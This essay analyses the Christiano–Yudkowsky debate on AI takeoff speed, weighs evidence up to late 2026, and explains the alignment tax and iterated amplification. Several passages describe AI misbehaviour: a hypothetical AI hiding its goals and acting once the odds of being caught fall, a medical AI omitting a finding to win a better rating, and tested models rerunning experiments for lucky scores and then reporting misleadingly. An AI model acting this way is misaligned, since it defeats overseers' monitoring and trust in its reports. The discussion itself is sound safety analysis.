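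Go is the most useful of these examples because the participants tried to measure the jump. Go programs had been improving by about 200 Elo points a year. (A 200-point advantage in Elo rating means winning about three games in four.) Christiano calculated that AlphaZero, DeepMind's later system, was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about five years, which would put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of schedule. Some of the gain came from using more computing power during play, and the rating method probably exaggerated it. Christiano first estimated that the system was about five years ahead of the competition, but by the end of his exchange with Yudkowsky his best guess was ten, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5".

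Christiano thought progress in Go jumped because few people had worked on it before a large laboratory took over from individual programmers. He expected similar jumps in any neglected field, but not where thousands of people had already made the easy improvements. In his view, new inventions usually start out too weak to matter much and attract an industry as they improve. The first aeroplane had to get much better before it was important. Even the atomic bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars to develop, in a country that accounted for roughly 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

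Yudkowsky thought this assumed investors would know where to look. Before the Wright brothers flew, people were spending far more on other ways to travel, and before the first nuclear reactor, armies were spending far more on other weapons. AI companies could similarly spend a trillion dollars while a small team built something decisive "off to one side". He added that heavy competition does not always keep companies close together, giving the example of the chipmaker TSMC, which had an advantage over rivals that were also investing billions.

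The disagreement is therefore partly about where money is invested. Christiano conceded that a company could still pull ahead even when companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars. He also said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion over its entire history to $1 trillion in a single year, because competitors would not have had time to explore the field.

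AI Impacts considered a version of the objection in which intelligence depends on one simple algorithm. It answered that people have invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities have been rare. That reply is fair if AI resembles other technologies, but Ngo pointed out that AI differs because the computing power available to its researchers grows exponentially. How that computing power affects a new idea depends on whether ideas and computing power are substitutes or complements.

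Suppose that a new idea saves a fixed $10 million of computing. It doubles the effective resources of a $10 million project but adds only 0.1% to those of a $10 billion project, so growth in computing makes progress smoother. If the idea instead makes any amount of computing ten times as effective, it is worth an extra $90 million of computing to the small project and $90 billion to the large one. The later someone finds it, the larger the jump in absolute terms. Ngo was very uncertain, but guessed that AI had moved from the first situation towards the second as researchers relied less on specialized knowledge and more on scale.

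I don't think Christiano has ruled out a late insight of this kind. Competition makes rivals less likely to overlook a valuable idea and gives them the means to copy one quickly, but neither effect is a guarantee. The objection is weaker against the claim that gradual progress is *more likely*, because Yudkowsky gave no reason why the missing idea must exist or why a single project must keep it to itself.

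### Does generality arrive at a threshold?

A related worry is that AI might be useful only for narrow tasks until it becomes general enough to learn almost anything. Christiano expected developers to accept a poor form of generality early. If they do, the first general AI will be unimpressive, and others will have time to build their own while it improves.

Yudkowsky called the first part of this "very plausibly true", but he did not see why such a system would take years to become dangerous. Its developers could quickly give it 100 times as much computing power, which nobody could do for an early human. It might also have strengths that early humans lacked, such as writing computer code and doing precise arithmetic. A mind with a chimpanzee's depth of thought and a computer's other abilities could be much more powerful than a chimpanzee.

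There is some evidence that AI can do important work with little generality. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* observed that AI had solved several "grand challenges" with systems far less general than people had expected to need. For example, a chess program can beat every human and be useless for almost everything else. This supports Christiano's view, because it means that AI can have large effects before it is fully general. It also means that success at a hard task may be weak evidence that general AI is close.

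AI Impacts considered whether human-level ability could be a threshold, since an AI slightly worse than a worker might be worth nothing to an employer, while one slightly better might replace the worker entirely. It replied that people vary a great deal in skill and a machine's advantage varies from task to task, so employers would start using it in some places long before others. This is a good answer for ordinary jobs, but a weaker one for a job that one system must do from beginning to end, such as running an AI research programme without human help.

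### Self-improvement and the nuclear comparison

Christiano argued that mediocre self-improvers will come before great ones, and Yudkowsky objected with a comparison to nuclear reactors. In a chain reaction, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the current one. Yudkowsky said there was "a very huge gap" in behaviour between a factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001.

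If each generation multiplies the number of neutrons by *k*, the number after *n* generations is the starting number multiplied by *k*ⁿ. A reaction that starts with 1,000 neutrons has about 368 after 1,000 generations if *k* is 0.999, and about 2,717 if *k* is 1.001. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has almost certainly died out, while the second has about 22 million neutrons. A 0.2% difference in *k* therefore determines whether there is an explosion.

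Suppose each improvement to an AI system enables it to find *k* further improvements of the same size. The process can continue without human help if *k* is above 1, but if *k* is below 1 it fades unless people keep adding improvements. So Yudkowsky is right that a system only slightly worse at self-improvement can have a much smaller effect in the end.

But the difference takes many generations to appear. At a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles about every 693 generations. If an AI took a day for each generation, the first doubling would take almost two years, and if it took a second, the doubling would take less than 12 minutes. Crossing 1 therefore produces a fast explosion only if the generations are short or the factor quickly rises well above 1.

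The arithmetic also suggests that developers would get some warning. While the factor *k* is below 1, one improvement by a person eventually produces 1/(1 − *k*) improvements in total, including itself. A factor of 0.5 doubles the value of human research, a factor of 0.9 multiplies it by 10, and a factor of 0.99 multiplies it by 100. If AI moves through these values over several years, its developers will notice that their research has sped up enormously before the AI can continue alone. They will get no such warning if the factor jumps from nearly zero to well above 1. We can't tell from the comparison with a reactor which to expect.

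Christiano's main reply in the discussion was that he expected AI to take over from human researchers when it was about as fast as they were. If people were doubling AI's capability once a year, an AI that could double its own capability in eleven months would already have overtaken them, so he asked why AI would overtake them only when it could do this in ten seconds. He suggested that doublings might take a year each while people did the research, then six months, then three months, and so on. The doublings after AI took over would then take only one year in total.

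Yudkowsky did not accept that "as fast as the humans" was a meaningful description. He asked when in history human intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution, and what the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress would measure. Christiano proposed measuring how much less computing power a given task needs each year, or how much better the results become for the same spending. Yudkowsky thought the first measure would be interesting but not obviously relevant.

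Cotra helped Christiano and Yudkowsky identify more exactly where they disagreed. Everyone agreed that an AI able to "foom" in two years would exist before one able to do it in two hours. Christiano thought the slower AI would exist years earlier. Yudkowsky thought the gap might be less than two years, in which case the faster AI could finish first.

Christiano's rough guess was that the time an AI needs to foom would halve every year. Getting from two years to two hours would then take about 13 years, and the two-year system would have finished long before that. If he is right, the first system to finish would be one that needed about 1.4 years. A system started earlier would be slow enough to finish later, and waiting for a faster one would lose more time than it saved. Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky instead expected the time needed to drop from infinity straight to a small number. Christiano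 agreed that this was probably the main disagreement.

AI Impacts added that feedback loops are common and rarely come to dominate the world. That is a weak argument against an intelligence explosion, because few feedback loops improve the ability that drives all other research. Christiano's argument about overtaking is better, but it depends on people using AI in research as soon as it is worth using. He said a "hard takeoff" would be very likely if people refused, or were unable, to use it and then suddenly changed their minds. By then the AI could be far beyond the point where it would otherwise have taken over. A rule that kept AI out of AI research for years and then lapsed could create the jump that Christiano otherwise thinks unlikely.

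### Most of the ideas, little of the effect

Yudkowsky's most general objection was that Christiano assumed too readily that gradual progress in technology would have gradual effects. An AI built from 19 of the 20 necessary ideas does not necessarily have 95% of its successor's intelligence, and an AI with 95% of the intelligence does not necessarily have 95% of the effect. He asked which earlier cryptocurrency had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth as many transactions.

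Alexander illustrated the problem with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Someone might publish a minor paper the year it goes from 5 to 15, but it transforms society the year it goes from 66 to 200. With the right measure, researchers could say afterward that progress was equally fast in both years, but this would not have helped anyone prepare.

Christiano replied that he was claiming earlier systems would be able to do practically the same things, and that he had no strong view about whether a precursor would contain 90% of the technology. He would be surprised if a research project produced something worth vastly more than it cost, but not if the most successful of many projects returned ten times its cost. Yudkowsky's examples of nearly complete inventions that did nothing are not direct counterexamples, because investors had little reason to spend heavily on them.

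Laws and habits can also limit the effects of an AI's abilities. Yudkowsky pointed out that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, but needed far longer to get permission to sell it. He thought AI might become able to drive safely a few years before the end of the world and still not be allowed to. Christiano answered that the early growth would come from factories, robots, solar panels, mining equipment and semiconductors, and that at least one country would probably allow them. Cotra added that companies could use AI in logistics and chip design without having customers use it directly. Yudkowsky accepted that if AI sped up the whole process of making chips, that speedup would matter more to an intelligence explosion than he usually imagined.

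Slow approval affects the race between developers less than it affects the public. If regulators keep every company's robots off the roads for five years, ordinary people will see little change, but the second-place company does not fall further behind. It may lose some of the revenue that Christiano expected to finance weaker systems, which could make a sudden jump in capability more likely. But it can still watch the leader and try to build something similar.

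An AI with hidden goals could start acting on them suddenly, even if its ability to hide them improved quite smoothly. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could conceal 95% of what its actions meant. It would expect people to catch it, so it would behave well and wait. If its plan had 100 steps and people had a 5% chance of noticing each one, it would have only a 0.6% chance of finishing unnoticed. If the chance of noticing each step fell to 0.1%, its chance of finishing unnoticed would rise to about 90%, and it might then decide to act.

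I think deception is the best example of a threshold that competition would not remove. Customers will not pay developers to make AI better at deceiving them, so the argument about profitable earlier versions does not apply. Companies could still see warning signs if weaker AIs tried to deceive them and failed. Yudkowsky expected developers to misread these signs, for example by congratulating a system on avoiding actions they disliked. A warning is also useful only if developers can fix the cause, which depends on how hard alignment is rather than on how smoothly capability grows.

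### World output may rise too late

Christiano's test judges a takeoff by world output, an approach Yudkowsky found alien. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until AI killed everyone, so there would never be a period of 3,000% growth. He also argued that world output is the sum of so many activities that it tends to stay smooth even when one changes dramatically. Growth could therefore look gradual until an AI no longer needed the human economy.

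Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, raised a broader objection. He argued that preparation should focus on the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could come before economic growth rises, or years after. The first very capable systems may be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, for example if each costs a million dollars a day to run. But a single copy might be enough to advise a political faction or to persuade a government that a faulty safety method works. Countries might also keep their best systems secret during a cold war instead of selling them.

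Kokotajlo compared this with European colonialism. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, although world output did not grow much faster until the 19th century. One reader replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. The United Kingdom's population had grown about 0.39% a year since 1500, compared with 0.14% over the previous 500 years. Kokotajlo agreed that the example supported him less than he had thought.

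The objection to output as a measure holds even without that example. Suppose developers build an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It takes control of the important decisions within a few months, but the economy still needs several years to build enough computers and robots for rapid growth. World output might double over four years before it doubled in one, so the takeoff would count as slow by Christiano's test, even though people had lost control before most of the growth began.

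Kokotajlo proposed looking at the conditions that people hope a slow takeoff will bring, such as whether small failures come before catastrophic ones, whether the leading AIs differ from one another, whether several developers have them, and whether many people are worried about the risk. A bet on these conditions would be harder to settle, but they are closer to what a careful developer needs to know. Even if Christiano is right that AI's abilities will improve gradually, a government that waited for the growth figures to confirm it could act too late.

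## Does the record since 2018 look gradual?

As of December 2026, the evidence on AI's abilities and on AI research itself fits Christiano's view fairly well, but the evidence on the economy does not, at least so far.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of general progress. It gives AI agents a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work by itself. Agents usually finish a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

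METR models an agent's chance of completing a task as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

Horizons have grown exponentially, and their doubling time has shortened. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By then, developers had trained several models much larger than GPT-4 and greatly expanded training by trial and reward, but this had not led to any very large jumps.

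The nearest thing to a sudden jump came in early 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and in January Cotra guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already felt much too conservative.

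At the 2025 rate, five hours would have grown to about seven and a half in that time, so 12 hours was roughly three months ahead of the trend. AI Impacts counted only jumps of ten years or more as notable discontinuities. Even the three-month lead may not be real, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) recalculated the horizon using only tasks it had never published, it got 7 hours 11 minutes, almost exactly on the trend. A handful of published AI research tasks accounted for most of the difference, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

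The trend is more reliable than any single point on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the human completion times were treated and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. But a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A horizon can therefore rise sharply in one range without much change in the underlying ability.

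With errors this large, METR's measure can rule out a jump of several years but not one of four months, which could be most of a developer's lead.

The best models have also become too capable for the tasks to measure well. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, came out in November and used much longer tasks, including some more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that need judgment. For example, when METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

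Progress on a different measure sped up sharply in 2026. OpenAI published figures for how well 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, predict text from the company's own codebase before any further training. The measure, log-perplexity, falls as predictions improve. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Christiano expected progress to accelerate, so this change is compatible with his view, whereas a large gap between one model and the next would not be. But someone who had prepared for 2026 by extrapolating the earlier trend would have badly underestimated progress on this measure.

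### Why scores on single tests jump

Scores on individual tests can rise much more abruptly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, a result that ARC Prize verified.

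A rise from 1% to 70% in eight months looks like a discontinuity, but steady improvement can produce it. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps, and a model has to get every one of them right. Suppose also that its chance of a mistake on each step halves every two months, starting at 10%:

| Month | Chance of a mistake on each step | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 8% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 28% |
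| 6 | 1.25% | 53% |
| 8 | 0.625% | 73% |

The model improves gradually in this example, and someone who tracked its mistakes could have predicted the result. The test score stays near zero while the model improves from terrible to poor, and once the score is near 100%, it stays there however good the model becomes. Averaging over many tests gives a smoother line because their scores rise steeply at different times.

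People also choose which tests to discuss. Researchers build new tests around problems that current models cannot solve, so scores start near zero and developers have a reason to work on those problems. The gap of almost 30 points between the two setups shows that a score also depends on the software around the model.

Yudkowsky could fairly answer that some important tasks behave more like the ARC test than like the average. If running a research programme takes 50 steps without a serious mistake, AI could go from useless to very good at it in eight months, even if the wider trend is smooth. The ARC results give him some support. They also support Christiano, because OpenAI was not the only company to pass through the steep section. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard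 setup in the same month.

### World output has barely moved

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how the US economy would differ without the AI boom. He found that building data centres had raised output by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, largely because most of the equipment is imported. Including the accompanying rise in the stock market, the effect was about 0.6%.

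These are effects of spending money on AI, not of using it. Furman thought AI was beginning to make the economy more productive, but called the signs "debatable and not large" and left them out of the estimate. A few months earlier, Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve had also judged the effect on productivity small so far (*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026). They found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent rise in productivity growth probably had older causes.

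The four-year doubling in Christiano's test requires growth of about 19% a year. At that rate, an economy grows 0.6% in less than two weeks. Furman's figure covers one country and excludes productivity, but correcting for both would still leave a large gap.

Christiano's test is still undecided, because world output has not doubled within either four years or one year, and the test is only about which happens first. A four-year interval starting now would end in December 2030. An interval that began two years ago could end sooner, but after two years of growth at 3%, output would have to grow by about 37% in each of the next two years to double.

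AI companies' revenue is growing far faster than the economy. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculated that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025. In the first months of 2026, it was growing at an annual rate of 8 times. Much of the increase came from Anthropic, whose revenue was growing about tenfold a year and becoming a larger share of the total.

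Growth like this could fail Christiano's test even without a jump. Suppose that AI's output adds to the rest of the world's output, which grows by 3% a year. If AI's output keeps multiplying at one of Todd's rates, it eventually becomes large enough for the whole economy to double in a year. The table shows how much world output grows over the four years before that.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI's share of world output when the one-year doubling begins | World growth over the previous four years | Takeoff by Christiano's test |
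|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times | 45% | 102% | Slow, barely |
| 4.7 times | 26% | 53% | Fast |
| 8 times | 14% | 31% | Fast |

The calculation is crude, because revenue is not the same as output and no industry can keep growing eightfold a year for long. People and AI may also need each other's work, which would spread the gains over more years. But the calculation does show that growth can be smooth without being slow. In the bottom row, AI's output grows by the same proportion every year, without any key missing ingredient or sudden discovery, and most people would still see very little change until shortly before AI transformed the economy.

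Abilities have also run ahead of economic effects for ordinary reasons. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, but most jobs depend on earlier conversations, other people and goals that nobody has written down. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on actual work from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google to check benchmark-based estimates of how long the tasks are that models complete there 80% of the time. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

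Investors, at least, have behaved much as Christiano said they would. Furman puts US spending on data centres and the equipment in them at roughly $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of output, already more than the country spent at the height of the late-1990s telecoms boom. It is hard to call AI a neglected field where one team might find something nobody else was looking for. But the spending has so far improved AI's capabilities faster than it has raised output, which makes Kokotajlo's objection that people could lose control before output rises more pressing than when he made it.

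### AI has begun to speed up AI research

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR's researchers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

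The public part of the case rests on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

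Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its researchers found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. The redactions are a good reason to be careful with the figure of two, but Anthropic's explanation suggests that it thinks its rivals are close enough to use what it knows.

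Whether the acceleration was gradual depends partly on which models one counts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), thought the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fit the data quite well. Mythos belongs to a larger family of models than the earlier Opus models, and larger models cost more to train and run. Some of the jump may therefore reflect higher spending, as in AI Impacts' example of an expensive gun that fires much faster but isn't much better value for money.

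Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for progress accelerated by AI, which applies if the company observes or expects the acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had gone further, calling it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, while agreeing that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

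Epoch AI set two models a harder task than helping researchers. It gave each model 3,000 hours of GPU time and asked it to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that it had never seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that, after adjusting for how much its method slowed training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying earlier work. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

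Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both wrote up the results misleadingly. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data did better but still fell short, so coming up with the method was not the only difficulty. This was one task based on one paper, and Owen and Bye expect later models to improve quickly.

METR's and Epoch AI's results are compatible. A model that cannot run a project alone can still write code, carry out experiments and find errors for people who can, which may let a company progress twice as fast. Christiano's claim that mediocre self-improvers come before great ones predicts this combination.

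In the comparison to a nuclear reactor, each improvement leads to *k* more, so a person's work is multiplied by 1/(1 − *k*). If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in speed, it multiplies progress by about 1.8, which corresponds to a *k* of roughly 0.44. This conversion is rough, but *k* has evidently not gone from nearly zero to above 1 in a single step, so Anthropic is getting the kind of warning that Christiano expected.

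### The olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on, because they expected many of the same things to happen before AI became very powerful. In late 2021 they found one question they disagreed on, which was whether an AI would perform well enough by 2025 to earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Christiano gave it 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

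In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold.

Yudkowsky gave this outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one on questions of this kind. If no AI had won gold, which Christiano thought 92% likely and Yudkowsky 84%, the same person should have favoured Christiano by only about 1.1 to one. A factor of two is modest evidence, and both men thought an AI gold was unlikely.

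The bet was also about when AI would reach gold, not whether it would get there in a jump. DeepMind's systems scored 28 points in 2024, one short of that year's gold threshold, and two companies reached gold the next year. This fits Christiano's picture of progress much better than one in which a single project leaps ahead, although he was wrong about how fast progress would be.

Other people who extrapolated from past trends have made the same mistake. Cotra's forecast for 2026 looked too low within two months. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Forecasters who believe that progress is continuous still don't know how fast it will be, and their belief may lead them to assume that the next few years will resemble the last few.

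Christiano has so far been right that many well-funded developers would improve AI at the same time, and that AI would assist research before taking it over. Yudkowsky has been right to doubt that almost finished technology would have almost all the effects of the finished version. AI can win gold medals in mathematics and double the pace of a leading laboratory while adding less than 1% to American output. Yudkowsky's prediction of a sudden final step remains unconfirmed, and the economy may yet catch up if that step is many years away. But Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. If that is even roughly correct, very powerful AI will arrive in an economy much like today's, as Yudkowsky expected and Christiano did not.

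## How did a fatal delay become a cost that can be paid?

Christiano never denied that an aligned AI might take longer to build than an unaligned one, but he disagreed about what a developer would lose by taking the extra time. If several developers have systems of nearly equal power, a careful developer that falls behind loses some customers, income and influence, but not everything. It can then reasonably ask whether it can withstand the loss and whether better research would reduce it.

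### Not much breathing room

Christiano explained this view at length in October 2018, in an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. As in *Takeoff speeds*, he expected that by the time the first developers had powerful AI, other people would have AI "almost as good", so the first developers would make no great windfall profit and would not have "that much breathing room". He thought this much more likely than what some people expected, which was that the first developers would have such a large advantage that they could take their time, be picky about how they used their systems, and still reshape the world.

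Christiano gave the example of an AI that takes over computers across the internet. He argued that by the time anyone can build a human-level AI, much dumber AIs will already have taken over all the computers that were easy to take over. People tend instead to imagine releasing a human-level AI into today's world, where it would find many badly defended machines.

If the leader has no decisive advantage, a rival that overtakes it doesn't gain one either, so a careful developer can survive coming second. But the leader also isn't far enough ahead to stop and finish its safety work. It has to keep its systems aligned for years with competitors close by, so it loses less from any one delay but may have to accept many of them.

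Christiano thought competition was "in some sense" the only reason there was a problem. If everyone's property were completely secure, a cautious person could use their own land and resources to develop AI as slowly as they liked, whatever other people did. In reality, people who develop technology faster end up with a larger share of the world's resources, even if nobody fights. But Christiano guessed that perhaps a third of the problem would remain without competition, because many people would use AI as soon as it was practical simply to have nicer things next year.

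He said nobody at the time knew how to build AI that was both as effective as possible and robustly beneficial. Developers would have to trade one against the other, and competition would push them towards effectiveness. He thought there were two ways to solve this: developers could all agree to build AI that does what people want, or researchers could make enough technical progress to remove the trade-off.

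If two companies agreed to meet the same safety standard, neither could easily prove that it was complying without giving away its research. Even showing the other company all the code on its computers would not be enough, because a hidden team could be doing the real work elsewhere. Christiano described two possible arrangements. Each company could let a limited number of people whom the other trusts work inside it, though it would be hard to give them enough information without giving them too much. Or the companies could let everything leak and agree on how to compensate the leader for losing its advantage. He thought agreement would be hardest if each side believed it was ahead.

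Christiano expected the difficulty of the problem to affect the outcome most, followed by people's behaviour and then by technical research done in advance. But he thought increasing advance research by 10% would be "incredibly cheap", while changing people's behaviour by a similar amount would be an "epic project". This helps to explain why he spent his time trying to remove the trade-off.

### A name for the trade-off

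In his 2019 talk *Current work in AI alignment* at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, Christiano defined the alignment tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Wiktionary, which quotes this definition, has found no earlier use of the phrase and notes that Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky.

An aligned system may take longer to develop, need more computing power, or be worse at its job, and the tax can include all of these disadvantages. One way to put them on a single scale is to compare the best aligned and unaligned systems that a developer could build with the same resources. If the unaligned system is worth *U* to the developer and the aligned one is worth *A*, the tax is 1 − *A*/*U*.

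The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to 100%, where people have to choose between unaligned AI and no AI at all. Christiano had said a couple of years earlier that anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead. That would be perfectly safe, but its tax is close to 100%, so the useful question about any safety method is how much of the AI's value it sacrifices.

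The 2018 interview contains a good example of how the tax could arise. Suppose an AI recommends a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with an argument about physics that no human can follow. If people approve the design, they are relying on a system they cannot check. If they refuse, they lose this design and every other one they can't understand. With a rule against approving such designs, people lose almost nothing while AI's ideas are simple, but they lose more as AI improves.

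The main slide from Christiano's talk, posted in *AI alignment landscape* (2019), divides the work of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with AI's impacts. In *Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts* (2019), AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that the tax appears only under alignment. For example, a medical AI that misses a tumour because it is bad at reading scans lacks competence, while one that notices the tumour but leaves it out of the report to get a better rating is misaligned. The tax includes only the cost of preventing the second kind of failure.

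Shah broadly agreed with the division. He hoped that an AI with the right motivation would check with people before doing anything unusual and irreversible, so the reliability of its other abilities would matter less. He thought coping with AI's impacts would also take extra work, and that the slide probably left this out for lack of space.

Counted this way, the tax covers only part of what it takes to make AI safe. Much of the work in Yudkowsky's comparisons with space probes and surgery would count towards competence rather than alignment. A low alignment tax doesn't make AI safe overall, because a well-motivated system can still be incompetent, and people can use it to do harm.

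### Paying the tax and reducing it

In the talk, Christiano separated ways of paying the tax from ways of reducing it. A company may pay because its leaders care enough about the risk, or because its competitors have agreed to pay too. Researchers can reduce the tax by finding cheaper ways to align AI. These are the two remedies from the interview, but neither now has to succeed completely.

Suppose the alignment tax is 50% and developers will accept at most 5%. If research reduces the tax to 10%, they still won't accept it. They also won't accept it if an agreement raises their limit to 15% but the tax stays at 50%. But if both happen, they will choose the aligned system. So even research that falls well short of eliminating the tax can make a weak agreement sufficient.

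Shah classed much policy work as helping to pay the alignment tax, since better coordination makes it easier for developers to accept extra costs. He noted that policy work can also help society cope with AI's impacts. His example was the concern over whether OpenAI should publish GPT-2, a 2019 language model. That concern gave researchers time to work on detecting machine-written text and helped developers coordinate on when not to release a model.

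Researchers can also reduce the tax in two ways. One way is to improve kinds of AI that are easier to align, such as systems whose beliefs about the world people can inspect. If these systems become as capable as opaque ones, nobody has to give anything up by choosing them. Christiano associated this approach with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The other way is to find methods of aligning the kinds of AI that companies are already building.

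Christiano preferred to work on existing kinds of AI. He wanted a general recipe for turning the products of any AI research programme, including its hardware, models and training algorithms, into an aligned system about as good as the one the programme would otherwise have produced. Later events have favoured this choice. The leading systems are still large neural networks, and anyone building a more readable kind of AI would have to catch up with an industry that has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on them.

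His main proposal at the time was iterated amplification. At the start of training, the AI is weaker than a person, so a human overseer can judge its work. Once it is about as capable as a person, the overseer uses several copies of it as assistants to judge a slightly better version, then uses copies of that version to judge the next. If this works, the overseer with these assistants is always more capable than the system in training, even when the system is far beyond any unaided human.

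The method could require little extra computing. If an overseer checks one in every thousand of the AI's decisions, for example, and uses ten copies of the AI for each check, the checks add only about 1% to the computing the AI needs during training. But the method depends on each version remaining aligned, since a flaw in one version could affect its judgement of all the later ones. Christiano said that by the end, the human's part would be minimal.

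### Losing ground once or losing it repeatedly

How far the alignment tax sets a developer back depends on how fast AI is improving and on whether the tax recurs. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer's capability doubles every *T* months. A developer that stops for *d* months then ends up with 2^(−*d*/*T*) of the capability it would otherwise have had.

| Doubling time | How far behind a six-month delay leaves the developer |
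|---|---|
| 12 months | 29% |
| 6 months | 50% |
| 3 months | 75% |

In the interview, Christiano suggested that the cost of a given AI ability might halve every six to twelve months. At that rate, a six-month delay would leave a developer between 29% and 50% behind, a serious loss but not obviously a fatal one. If the developer then improves as fast as everyone else, it stays behind by the same proportion.

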